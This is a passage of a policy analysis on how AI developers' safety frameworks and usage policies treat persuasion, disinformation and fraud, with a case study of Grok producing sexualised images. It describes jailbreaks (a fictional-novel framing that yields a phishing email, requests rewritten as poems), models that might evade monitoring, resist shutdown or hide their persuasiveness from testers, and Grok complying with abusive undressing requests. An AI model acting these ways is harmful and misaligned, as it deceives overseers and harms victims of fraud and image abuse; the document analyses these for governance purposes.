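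OpenAI has continued to use the measures that replaced the persuasion category. On 8 October it published a post about disrupting "false front" operations, and three weeks later it published an updated Model Spec.

### Anthropic's division of labour

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) distinguishes its scope from that of the company's Usage Policy most explicitly in version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025. The introduction to that version acknowledges that catastrophic risks are not the only ones that matter, and assigns misinformation, incitement to violence, hateful behaviour, and "fraudulent or abusive practices" to the Usage Policy.

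Persuasion appears only in a footnote. Anthropic recognised that highly persuasive models might be risky, but considered the ability "not yet sufficiently understood" to include in its commitments and was consulting experts on it. The company had a list for poorly understood risks, covering capabilities that needed investigation but did not yet have a threshold. Cyberattacks were on that list, and Anthropic promised to test models for them, but it made no such promise for persuasion.

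The division was less complete than the introduction suggests. Anthropic's safety framework grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels and required every model to meet at least the second, ASL-2. That level required Anthropic to enforce its Usage Policy and to have automated ways of detecting misuse, so the framework included some protection against fraud and misinformation. But no amount of fraud would have moved a model to the next level, because the thresholds for that concerned weapons and automated AI research.

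Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, now describes the division in only part of a sentence, where the Usage Policy and research on societal impacts "address other concerns". It no longer mentions misinformation or fraud by name, and it omits the earlier footnote about persuasion.

Anthropic's new list of thresholds covers known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Like disinformation, manipulation and fraud, cyberattacks have no separate threshold, so the list doesn't leave out only small or diffuse harms. The company now uses "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems".

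Version 3.4 mentions manipulation, but as something a model might do on its own initiative. As AI systems become more capable, developers may need evidence that the systems do not tend to deceive, manipulate or sabotage users. A chatbot that manipulated its users to serve its own goal would be relevant to that assessment, whereas the Usage Policy would govern a political consultant's use of the same chatbot to manipulate voters.

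Anthropic could assess that kind of misuse without rewriting its policy. It now publishes regular Risk Reports, which must cover the listed threats but can include others. Anthropic has to explain in the reports how it chose the catastrophic risks it examined.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic has a separate document for its legal duties, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. The risks Anthropic evaluates there include cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). These closely match the risks in California's definition.

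### Google's threshold for manipulation

Of the three companies, only Google currently has a threshold for manipulation in its framework. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced it that September in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* and described it as a way to apply the company's earlier research on how generative AI manipulates people.

A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to "systematically and substantially" change people's beliefs and behaviour in certain high-stakes contexts over the course of their interactions with it. The change must also be one that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. One remarkable conversation or a small shift in opinion about something unimportant would not be enough.

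Because the definition refers to interactions, it fits some disinformation campaigns better than others. Suppose an operator uses a chatbot to hold private conversations with undecided voters. The voters are interacting with the model, so the definition could apply if the conversations were effective enough. It fits less well if the operator has the model write 10,000 social media posts, because the readers never interact with the model. OpenAI's definition covers both campaigns because it refers to influence operations in general, but OpenAI has no threshold for them.

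Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) keeps the threshold but labels it "exploratory", and Google warns that it may change the threshold substantially as research develops. Google still tests for warning signs that a model is approaching the threshold, and then prepares a response. If the model reaches it, staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards are good enough. An internal body must accept the remaining risk before Google releases the model widely.

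Google measures the additional harm against a fixed baseline, a world without generative AI. But when it decides whether its safeguards are adequate, it can consider what other public models can do. Releasing a manipulative model is easier to justify if people can already get a similar one with weaker protections elsewhere. Google can also consider how often people have tried to misuse such models and how serious the results were, which lets it use evidence from everyday abuse.

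The April version also introduced a lower threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, for risks that are "significant" but not severe. Google applies safeguards in proportion to these risks. This could have suited manipulation, since many influence operations do real damage but fall far short of catastrophe. So far, Google has set tracked levels only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for models that might undermine human control. It has none for manipulation or cyberattacks, though it may add more as its threat models develop.

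Google's threshold could cover some fraud if the expected harm were severe enough, although it does not mention scams. A model that persuaded thousands of people to hand over their savings would be changing beliefs and behaviour, arguably in a high-stakes context, and Google does not limit the definition to politics. Google leaves less serious risks to its other safety practices.

### The other large developers

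Microsoft's framework of February 2025 covered weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy. Amazon's, from the same month, covered the first two and automated AI research. xAI's framework of August 2025 divided risks into malicious use, mainly involving weapons and cyberattacks, and loss of control. None of the three had a category for manipulation or fraud.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, also from February 2025, had no category for persuasion but did include fraud. Under cybersecurity, Meta listed widespread economic damage from large-scale long-form scams as a catastrophic outcome, alongside the automated hacking of well-protected companies. In such scams, which include romance scams, the criminal builds the victim's trust over many messages. Meta could therefore hold back a model because of the scams it might enable.

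The table shows where each document puts these harms.

| Document | Disinformation and manipulation | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, December 2023 | Tracked category with four levels; High blocks release | An example at the Medium level of persuasion |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | Outside the framework | No category |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 | Listed risk with no tiers | No category; theft by an autonomous model comes under loss of control |
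| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, May 2025 | Misinformation left to the Usage Policy; persuasion in a footnote | Left to the Usage Policy |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, July 2026 | Not named; "other concerns" left to the Usage Policy and research | Not named; same arrangement |
| Google, *Frontier Safety Framework*, April 2026 | Exploratory threshold; no lower tracked level | No category; the manipulation threshold might cover extreme cases |
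| Meta, *Frontier AI Framework*, February 2025 | No category | A catastrophic outcome under cybersecurity |
| Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, 2025 frameworks | No category | No category |

### Where fraud could still come under a framework

OpenAI did not adopt Meta's approach, although it credits Meta's framework with helping to shape its own five criteria. Parts of OpenAI's documents still come close to covering fraud.

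Under OpenAI's framework, a model can count as High in the cyber category because it would greatly increase the number of cyberattacks, even if each attack were of a familiar kind. The framework has no equivalent threshold for large numbers of small deceptions. The cyber category is therefore clearly relevant if criminals use a model to break into 50,000 bank accounts, but much less so if they use it to persuade the same 50,000 customers to transfer the money themselves.

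One of OpenAI's Research Categories, autonomous replication and adaptation, comes closer to counting aggregate harm. It describes a model that can survive, copy itself, resist being shut down and gather resources, and that can also commit illegal acts that "collectively" cause severe harm. Thousands of small frauds could meet that last condition, whether the model committed them on a person's instructions or on its own initiative. OpenAI plans to turn this into a Tracked Category, but an ordinary chatbot that helps a scammer has none of the other abilities in the description.

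OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses fraud indirectly, by including theft in loss of control. Loss of control includes any autonomous conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, the same crimes that SB 53 lists. But the framework's tiers for loss of control describe how well a model works alone, understands its situation and avoids monitoring, not how many people it could cheat or how much money it could take.

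OpenAI's provisions therefore apply only when hacking is involved or a model acts largely by itself. A scammer who only uses a chatbot to draft messages meets neither condition, so OpenAI has to deal with that customer under its usage policy.

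## Are the reasons for leaving these harms out of the frameworks sound?

Developers have good reasons for keeping ordinary scams and small influence operations out of the tests that decide whether they release a model. Those reasons are much weaker for a model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. OpenAI's framework stopped covering both problems when the company removed persuasion from it in April 2025, and people who debated the change often treated them as one.

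OpenAI did not say which of its criteria persuasion failed to meet. But across several documents, developers and their defenders give five reasons for leaving such harms out: the damage is slow enough to correct, pre-release tests can't measure it, the tools to cause it already exist, other institutions are better placed to stop it, and a framework works best with a short list of risks.

### The published tests

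OpenAI tracks a risk in its *Preparedness Framework* only if the risk meets all five of these criteria:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable chain of causes leading from frontier AI to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of a model's abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: a plausible scenario would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
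- Net new: people could not already cause the same outcome with existing tools, such as those of 2021. An outcome can count as new because of its scale, its cost or the kind of person who could bring it about.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the severe harm immediately, or it is inevitable because nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

The Frontier Model Forum lists four features that make a risk especially suitable for a framework: the model adds to the risk instead of replacing an equally effective tool, such as a search engine; the harm could be severe and large in scale; there is a credible path to that harm; and the harm could be instantaneous or irreversible. The Forum does not require a risk to be measurable, and it accepts that a credible risk may still be unlikely.

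The table applies both sets of tests to the two main kinds of diffuse misuse.

| Test | Fraud in large volume | Influence operations |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible, or credible | Probably passes; cheaper and better messages can reach more victims | Passes for harm to elections, but the path to mass deaths or enormous losses is indirect |
| Measurable (OpenAI only) | Mostly fails; tests can't show how many scammers will use the model | Mostly fails, for the same reason |
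| Severe | Fails case by case; the total might pass, depending on the period and on AI's share of the losses | Usually fails OpenAI's definition, which counts only deaths, grave injuries and economic damage |
| Net new, or heightened marginal risk | Disputed; the crime is old, but its cost and scale may be new | Disputed, for the same reason |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | The total grows slowly, though many victims never recover their money | Usually slow, though an election result is hard to reverse |

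Fraud does worst on the measurability test, and influence operations do worst on the severity test. Under OpenAI's rules, a risk must pass every test to be on the tracked list.

### Two questions in the dispute over persuasion

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, collected reactions the day after OpenAI removed the persuasion category. One outside AI safety researcher, who lacked his employer's permission to speak publicly, thought terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with disinformation and malicious persuasion. Zach Stein-Perlman also agreed with the removal in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post that otherwise criticises the company heavily. He was somewhat worried about models that manipulate and deceive, but less worried about models changing people's views, which had been OpenAI's focus.

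Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that makes tools against AI-manipulated content, called the change a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, argued that OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion could be extremely dangerous for children, for people who know little about AI, or in authoritarian states.

In Goldman and Kahn's article, Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, also attacked the new framework, but over a different passage. He objected to a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protection.

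Zvi Mowshowitz made the most detailed case against removing persuasion from OpenAI's framework, but was mainly concerned with the top level of the old scale, where a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. Typical scams were two levels lower, at Medium, and Mowshowitz accepted that other OpenAI teams and society should deal with risks at that level.

So the dispute involved two questions. The first is whether a framework should cover extreme persuasive ability, which might let a single operator do enormous damage. The second is whether it should cover a large volume of ordinary abuse, in which no message needs to be unusually persuasive. A person can consistently answer yes to the first and no to the second, as Mowshowitz roughly does. Radsch's concern was closer to ordinary abuse, since a model can harm a child without being able to fool everyone. But none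 of these critics argued that OpenAI should count small harms together when deciding whether its threshold had been reached.

### Slow harms and correctable harms

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* best captures the argument about speed when it refers to the "lower velocity" of harm from manipulation and the "viability of social defenses". Google used these points to explain why it doesn't recommend more expensive protection against the theft of a manipulative model's parameters, not to argue for leaving manipulation out. It recommends the same security level for manipulation as for its cyber and weapons thresholds, one that guards against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

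OpenAI's fifth criterion gives speed more weight by ruling out tracking for any harm that is slow and correctable. The idea behind it is sensible, because a developer can notice losses that build up over months and then ban accounts, retrain the model or withdraw it. A developer might have no such opportunity after someone releases a pathogen. Even Mowshowitz, who strongly dislikes the criterion, concedes that there is good reason to leave a harm out of a framework if people can deal with it after it starts.

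For fraud, it matters whether "correctable" means stopping further losses or repairing past ones. Suppose a new model adds $50 million a month to fraud losses, and its developer takes six months to notice and respond. By then the victims have lost $300 million, and many will never get their money back. But this total is far below OpenAI's figure for severe harm, and the developer's response prevents much larger losses later.

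The argument therefore works for ordinary fraud as long as someone measures the losses and can connect them to a model. This dependence on measurement is a weakness because systematic data on AI scams is scarce, and steady losses could continue for years without anyone knowing how much a particular model contributed. Influence operations are even harder to notice because their operators try to hide them.

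The slow pace of these harms doesn't neatly separate them from the risks OpenAI tracks, either. Stein-Perlman considers misuse in biology, chemistry and cyberattacks relatively low-stakes when a developer controls access to the model, because small-scale misuse will probably happen and be noticed before large-scale misuse, and the developer can then withdraw the model. If that is right, developers can also respond after release to the risks OpenAI tracks. They can't do so in the same way with an open-weight model, whether the misuse involves viruses or romance scams.

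According to Mowshowitz, Meta was the first to propose the requirement, which OpenAI also uses, that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. Yet Meta's framework included large-scale scams among its catastrophic outcomes, so a company can apparently accept the requirement without concluding that it excludes fraud.

The argument that harms can be corrected later is harder to apply to extreme persuasion. Mowshowitz's main objection is that people might be unable to undo the harm because the model would have persuaded them not to. If a model convinced most of a country's voters and politicians that nobody should restrict it, the change might take years and be reversible in theory, but the people who would have to reverse it would no longer want to. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's current concerns about persuasion as "mundane and reversible" and doesn't expect the threat to stay that way.

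Developers wrote the frameworks to prepare for abilities that models do not yet have, so the fact that no model has done anything like this to a country isn't much of a reason to leave this harm out.

### What tests before release can measure

OpenAI prefers to monitor for influence operations after release instead of testing for them beforehand. The unnamed researcher in Goldman and Kahn's article made a similar point, that persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release. For ordinary abuse this is a strong argument, because a model's ability is only one part of the total harm. For a scam:

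*total loss = people contacted × share who pay × average payment*

A test with volunteers might give a rough estimate of the share of people who would pay a scammer, but it can't show how many people scammers will contact. Suppose scams using one model fool 2 per cent of people and scams using another fool 1 per cent. If scammers contact 10,000 people with the first model and a million with the second, there will be 200 victims from the first and 10,000 from the second. If each victim pays the same amount, the second model does fifty times as much damage, even though it looked safer in testing.

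Influence operations also depend on much more than a model's writing. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. The operators used a website of copied and misattributed academic work and an index that portrayed Russia favourably, and they tried to hide where they were from. OpenAI found the wider operation after investigating AI-generated social media posts. Testing the model before release could not have revealed the website or the people behind it.

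The argument is weaker as a reason for making no commitment. OpenAI also relies on monitoring to control the risks it tracks, and for those risks it has to judge before release whether the safeguards are good enough. It could assess its fraud monitoring in a similar way without predicting how many scammers will sign up.

The difficulty of measuring persuasion also doesn't explain why OpenAI left it out of its Research Categories. OpenAI created that list partly for abilities that need more research before anyone can measure them rigorously. If persuasion is hard to test but could contribute to severe harm, it seems to fit that description.

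Stein-Perlman distinguishes abilities that would be unacceptable for even one team to misuse from those that might worry a developer only if a hundred teams misused them. A developer whose monitoring stops 95 out of 100 fraud gangs of equal size has prevented most of the harm. If it stops 95 out of 100 groups trying to make a biological weapon, the remaining five could still cause a catastrophe. Records of how often people get round a model's safeguards are therefore much more reassuring for fraud than for biological weapons.

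The unnamed researcher also called persuasion more "amorphous and ambivalent" than weapons or cyberattacks. Persuasion can do good, and Goldman and Kahn mention research in which talking with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. But many of the abilities the frameworks track can do both good and harm. The Frontier Model Forum notes that research skills useful for discovering drugs could also help people develop biological weapons.

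The vagueness of manipulation is a bigger problem. The Forum observes that countries generally recognise the extreme risks in frameworks, while culture might affect how people see other risks from AI. Governments may disagree about whether a campaign is an influence operation or public information, which makes it hard to decide what a test should count as harmful. Fraud has a clearer definition, so this objection applies less to scams.

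Extreme persuasion is also hard to measure, but for different reasons. Testing before release is at least the right kind of method, because extreme persuasion depends on what a model can do rather than how many people use it. OpenAI used to rate its models for persuasion, and Google still tests for manipulation. But researchers can't ethically test the highest levels by trying to talk volunteers into ruining themselves. Another problem, which Mowshowitz points out, is that a model at OpenAI's old Critical level could presumably convince the people talking to it that it was not that persuasive.

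### Tools that already exist

Most AI-assisted scams are familiar scams with better writing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who found victims through unsolicited text messages, fake job offers and social media advertisements. One network often targeted American men in their forties who worked in medicine, replying to their posts about golf. In each case, the scammers used ChatGPT to write messages that might be "more engaging and less obviously non-native than traditional scams".

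AI-written scam messages seem like a modest improvement to an old crime, so marginal risk is a natural argument for leaving fraud out of the frameworks. If OpenAI delayed a model because it wrote good scam messages, scammers could use a different model or write the messages themselves, and the delay would mainly affect honest customers.

OpenAI's definition of "net new" supports this argument less than it first appears to, because an outcome can count as new for its cost or scale even if people could already produce it in some form. Suppose a gang needed twenty fluent English speakers to run a scam in 2021 and now needs one person with a chatbot. The scam is the same, but a much smaller gang can run it for much less money. OpenAI already worries, under its cyber category, about a model that greatly increases the number of familiar attacks.

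That doesn't put ordinary fraud on the tracked list, because the new outcome must also be severe. A scam that costs 90 per cent less to run is net new in this sense, but it meets the severity test only if the additional fraud causes an enormous loss. Only evidence, not the definition, can show whether AI adds that much fraud.

Comparing each model with its rivals also allows the risk creep that the Forum warns about, because every company can truthfully say that scammers would switch to another model if it withdrew its own. OpenAI is more careful about this argument with tracked risks. It treats a rival's release of a dangerous model as a reason to reconsider its safeguards, but not to remove the category. It may adjust the safeguards only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

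The marginal-risk argument is a weak reason to leave out extreme persuasion. No tool available in 2021 could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests, so a model that could do this would be among the clearest examples of a net new risk.

### Remedies outside the company

OpenAI gave this reason when it removed persuasion from its framework, writing that many of the problems "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". A bank can delay a suspicious payment, and a social network can remove a group of fake accounts, whether a proprietary model, an open-weight model or a person wrote the messages. A developer usually sees only the text that a customer asks for, not the payment or the audience.

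In its public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) supports bans on intentionally distributing AI-generated content to mislead voters, and disclosure rules for some political advertising. It wants AI tools to add signals to images, audio and video that help people find out where the material came from. It also supports making it a crime to distribute fake intimate images of people without their consent.

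These measures fit deepfakes better than most diffuse misuse. The signals OpenAI describes are for audiovisual content, so they would not identify a written romance scam or ten thousand fake comments. The agenda comes closest to addressing fraud when it supports protecting people from deceptive impersonation. Laws against misleading voters may also do little to deter an operator in another country.

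OpenAI's framework normally covers risks even when managing them requires help from society. For models with critical biological capabilities, OpenAI's planned response includes contributing to better public policy and pandemic preparedness, and for cyberattacks it includes contributing to better defensive tools and policies. OpenAI combines these outside defences with commitments of its own. The need for society's help is a good reason not to expect OpenAI to solve fraud alone, but it doesn't explain why the company should have no threshold for persuasion.

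Mowshowitz accepts that society has to deal with many kinds of persuasion, but thinks the argument fails if a model can persuade the public of almost anything, because that public would struggle to organise its own defence. Mowshowitz also argues that OpenAI should not leave the problem to others even at the old High level, where a model could influence a whole country.

### The case for a short list

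OpenAI sets a high bar so that the most severe risks "receive attention commensurate with their magnitude". The Frontier Model Forum similarly argues that ranking risks by severity helps companies divide their resources sensibly. Every tracked category takes staff time for threat modelling, testing and review.

Strict safeguards can also be expensive. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing costs of its most capable training runs. A company that paid this much to control every kind of abuse would have a strong incentive to weaken the rules for every kind.

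Ordinary fraud would be hard to fit into a framework built on capability thresholds. Mowshowitz expected that by 2025 every decent model would reach at least Medium, the level at which OpenAI's old scale placed typical scams. If OpenAI treated this level as a reason to delay a release, it would have to either delay nearly every model or routinely release models that had crossed the threshold. This is probably the best reason not to add everyday scams to the existing system in the same form as biological weapons.

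A framework that covers only a few risks does not necessarily treat them strictly. OpenAI's requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk from a model at the High threshold. Stein-Perlman objects that this doesn't indicate how much assurance is enough, and concludes that the framework isn't much of a commitment. Including cyber risks in the framework also didn't ensure that they got close attention. According to Constantin's account of remarks by OpenAI's chief scientist, the company underestimated what the model that broke into Hugging Face could do, and so was not using its new monitoring on that model.

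Leaving risks out of the frameworks also has a downside. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as AI systems were approaching them. That concern applies most directly to extreme persuasion. Setting a threshold for extreme persuasion would require extra research and testing, but it would not delay ordinary models that fell well below the threshold.

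## How do usage policies work, and how well are they enforced?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all prohibit fraud, deceptive impersonation and attempts to mislead people about elections. They train their models to refuse such requests, filter what users type and what models write, and ban abusers they catch. They don't publish the share of abuse that gets past them, so outsiders know much more about the rules than about how well the companies enforce them.

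### What the rules prohibit

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, cover most forms of diffuse misuse in a few short lines. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, is much longer and gives examples under each heading. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) dates from 17 December 2024 and had not changed by August 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
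|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Bans "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" | Bans "fraudulent activities, schemes, scams, extortion, phishing" and social engineering | Bans "frauds, scams, or other deceptive actions", and phishing |
| Impersonation | Same line; also bans using a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity" | Bans impersonating real people or organisations, or inventing fake ones, to mislead people | Bans impersonating anyone "without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive" |
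| Political campaigning | Banned, along with lobbying | No general ban; bans deception and voter intimidation | No general ban |
| Influence operations | No separate rule; bans election interference and using its services to "manipulate or deceive people" | A separate section on deceptive campaigns | No separate rule; bans deceptive claims about "governmental or democratic processes" |

The companies differ most over truthful political campaigning, which OpenAI prohibits. *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, an OpenAI help page, defines political campaigning as generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, so whether a user breaks the rule depends partly on volume. Asking for help with one letter to a neighbour is probably allowed, but ordering ten thousand versions of it is not.

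Anthropic once had a similar ban and has loosened it twice. Its June 2024 policy barred users from promoting any candidate, party or political issue. In September 2025 Anthropic relaxed this but still barred "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic removed that rule in November 2026. A campaign can now ask Claude, Anthropic's model, to write a different truthful message for each voter. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, lists personalised targeting among the methods of harmful manipulation.

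Anthropic made its rules on deception more explicit at the same time. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that state media, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and news sites. The company already prohibited this, but its rules were scattered across sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. A new section covers both political and commercial deception, including fake reviews and networks of websites that plant false corroboration for search engines and AI systems to find. It also prohibits building or selling the tools for such campaigns, so it applies to a firm that supplies fake accounts but posts nothing itself.

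OpenAI's changes to its usage policies in 2025 and 2026 had little to do with fraud or politics. In October 2025 it adopted one set of rules for all its products. The November 2026 update mainly concerns training rival models on OpenAI's outputs, protecting children, high-stakes decisions and national security.

The older entries in OpenAI's changelog record a larger change. In 2021 and much of 2022, OpenAI reviewed applications built on its models before they went live, and it did not allow tools that generated tweets or Instagram posts. In October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval. The following month, three weeks before it launched ChatGPT, it stopped requiring them to register their applications and said it would monitor for violations instead. The earlier pre-release reviews covered each customer's product, not the model. Reviewing every use by hand would not be feasible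 for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

### From a refusal to a ban

Developers first try to stop abuse by training the model to refuse harmful requests. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, calls the protections on hosted models "modestly effective". Requests and answers are hard to check against a policy because they can take any form. The same model may also refuse a request once and accept it the next time.

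Users can also disguise what they want. In an example Rescorla takes from Kang and colleagues, the user tells the model that they are working on a novel about Bob, a very convincing employee of a ticket company. After some questions about Bob's marketing work, the user asks for the email in which Bob offers Alice exclusive concert tickets if she sends her credit card details. The result is a usable phishing email, one that tricks people into giving up private information. Bisconti and colleagues got several models to answer forbidden requests by rewriting them as poems.

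Users sometimes don't need to disguise a prohibited request. Researchers at the Mozilla Foundation took about five minutes to make personalised American campaign advertisements with an ordinary ChatGPT subscription, despite OpenAI's ban, and concluded that OpenAI did not appear to enforce it. Their experiment was a fair test of refusals, but it could not show whether OpenAI would have noticed an account that produced thousands of such advertisements, which is the kind of use that OpenAI's current definition covers.

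The next layer is classifiers, separate programs that check users' inputs and the main model's outputs for signs of abuse. A classifier can stop an answer before the user sees it. According to SC Media, OpenAI may also send a cyberattack request to a safer or less capable model, or pass the case on for enforcement. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* makes clear that a user who runs into a block has not necessarily broken a rule. Security researchers, for example, ask many questions that a criminal might also ask.

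Refusals and simple classifiers work best when a request is harmful on its face, but much of the text that scammers need looks harmless. One network that OpenAI caught wrote to American doctors about golf, and a friendly message about golf breaks no rule. A persuasive email from a real charity doesn't break one either, and a fake charity's email may be identical. The model doesn't have access to the facts that distinguish them, such as whether the charity exists.

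Many requests together reveal more. Suppose that one account in 10,000 belongs to a scammer, and that each of an account's requests contains a weak clue, one and a half times as likely to come from a scammer as from an honest user. If the clues are independent, then after *n* requests:

*odds that the user is a scammer = (1 / 9,999) × 1.5ⁿ*

After one request, the probability is about 0.015 per cent, which is too low for a sensible company to act on. It rises to 0.6 per cent after ten requests, 25 per cent after twenty and 95 per cent after thirty. In practice it rises more slowly, because the clues overlap, but evidence still builds up over many requests. Developers therefore look for patterns across a whole account, such as hundreds of near-identical messages to different people, or several names and life stories for the same supposed sender.

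Scammers use more than one account to make their activity harder to spot. If a scammer sends one request from each of thirty accounts, each account looks almost innocent until somebody connects them. Anthropic therefore prohibits coordinating malicious activity across accounts, automating account creation, and returning under a new account after a ban. Payment details, IP addresses and similar wording can help a developer link accounts.

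Even a good detector wrongly flags many honest users when scammers are rare. If 100 of a million accounts belong to scammers, a detector that catches 95 per cent of scammers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else would flag 95 scammers and 9,999 honest users. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged accounts would deserve a ban. Companies can require stronger evidence, which lets more scammers through, or have people review the flagged accounts, which takes time.

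AI companies generally enforce usage policies by combining automated detection with human review. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes investigators finding fraud networks that probably worked from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, and used ChatGPT for scripts, translation, impersonation and conversations with victims. An investigator who recognises a network can ban all its known accounts together, which is much more useful than removing them one at a time, because an operator who loses one account can carry on with the others.

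Google notifies users of confirmed violations of its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* and may restrict users who repeatedly break it, according to its help page on enforcement. The restriction can extend to the user's whole Google account, a serious loss for anyone who keeps email and photographs there. Both Google and OpenAI let users appeal. Rijo points out that Anthropic used to threaten action if it "learned" of a violation and now needs only to "suspect" one. Anthropic has also added warnings and usage limits as milder penalties. The lower standard should help against scammers who leave only weak clues, but it will also affect a larger number of honest customers unless Anthropic uses the milder penalties when it is unsure.

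Finally, a company can share what it has found. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company shared intelligence with authorities and other companies "where appropriate" in the cases it describes. A bank or messaging service may be able to use a lead to stop payments or close accounts that the developer can't reach. But developers keep a good deal of discretion over whether to report fraud. In their usage policies, OpenAI and Anthropic commit to reporting child sexual abuse material to outside bodies, but make no similar commitment about scams.

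### What the companies publish

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas, including scams and influence operations, and range from a network of fake dating apps to systems for identifying dissidents. The report describes in detail who the attackers were, what they used Claude for and, in its cyber cases, how much Claude increased the speed, scale and depth of their work.

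Such reports are useful to other investigators, who can look for the same tricks on their own services, but they are a poor guide to the amount of abuse. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and warns that they "aren't typical misuse". Readers would learn nothing new from a thousand routine romance scams, so a threat report would probably leave most of them out, even if they cost victims more than the novel cases did.

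Companies also publish some enforcement numbers. Anthropic, for example, releases totals of banned accounts and appeals, but a rise in bans could mean more abuse, better detection, or the same people opening new accounts after each ban.

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that requests that broke the company's election rules appeared in about 0.002 per cent of the 250,000 conversations it analysed from one week. For comparison, about 0.51 per cent of American conversations in Anthropic's consumer app were about elections or voting.

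The rate of 0.002 per cent represents only five of 250,000 conversations, so chance alone could easily have halved or doubled it. Even a rate this low can produce a lot of abuse on a large service, since 0.002 per cent of 100 million conversations would be 2,000. Analysing conversations separately is also likely to miss requests that look harmless until someone sees them together.

To calculate the share of abuse it catches, a company would need to know how much it misses. It could estimate this by asking testers to run realistic scams against consenting volunteers, using accounts its investigators don't know about. If the testers opened 200 accounts and the company banned 120 within a month, that would suggest it catches about 60 per cent of that kind of scam in that time. Without a test like this, outsiders can't tell whether a company that bans 100,000 scammers has missed 10,000 others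 or a million.

### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, Elon Musk's social network, X, gave users a one-click way to use Grok, the model from his AI company, xAI, to alter pictures posted there. Users began telling Grok to undress the women in other people's photographs or put them in bikinis. Grok often complied and posted the results in public, where the women and their acquaintances could see them. Some of the pictures were of children. xAI's own policy already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people.

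The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in the eleven days from 29 December to 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group examined a random sample of 20,000 images out of about 4.6 million and scaled up the result. The New York Times estimated that Grok made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

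Neither number measures how many people were victims, because one person could appear in many images. The campaign group also included pictures of people in swimwear or underwear without establishing whether they had agreed to the edit. If only a tenth of the group's 3 million images were abusive, that would still be 300,000 in less than two weeks.

Musk and X at first put the responsibility on users, warning that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Indian officials said that X had blocked about 3,500 pieces of content and deleted around 600 accounts after their government complained. On 9 January, X limited Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers, which a spokesman for the British prime minister called insulting to victims. On 14 January, X announced technical measures to stop Grok from editing pictures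 of real people into revealing clothing. When Reuters reporters tested Grok after that announcement, it still produced sexualised images for 45 of their first 55 requests, including many where they had told it that the person did not consent.

Governments reacted quickly. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok on the weekend of 10 January. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue. California's attorney general began an investigation two days later and then ordered xAI to stop creating and distributing such images. The European Commission opened formal proceedings against X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which allows fines of up to 6 per cent of revenue. French prosecutors, who were already investigating X, searched its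 Paris offices in February.

Enforcement failed at the first stage. Most of the requests were obviously abusive, so X could have prevented much of the harm with a model that refused them or a classifier that checked the finished images. Instead, X built a tool that made the abuse easier and then tried to punish users, but investigators working account by account could not keep up with 190 images a minute.

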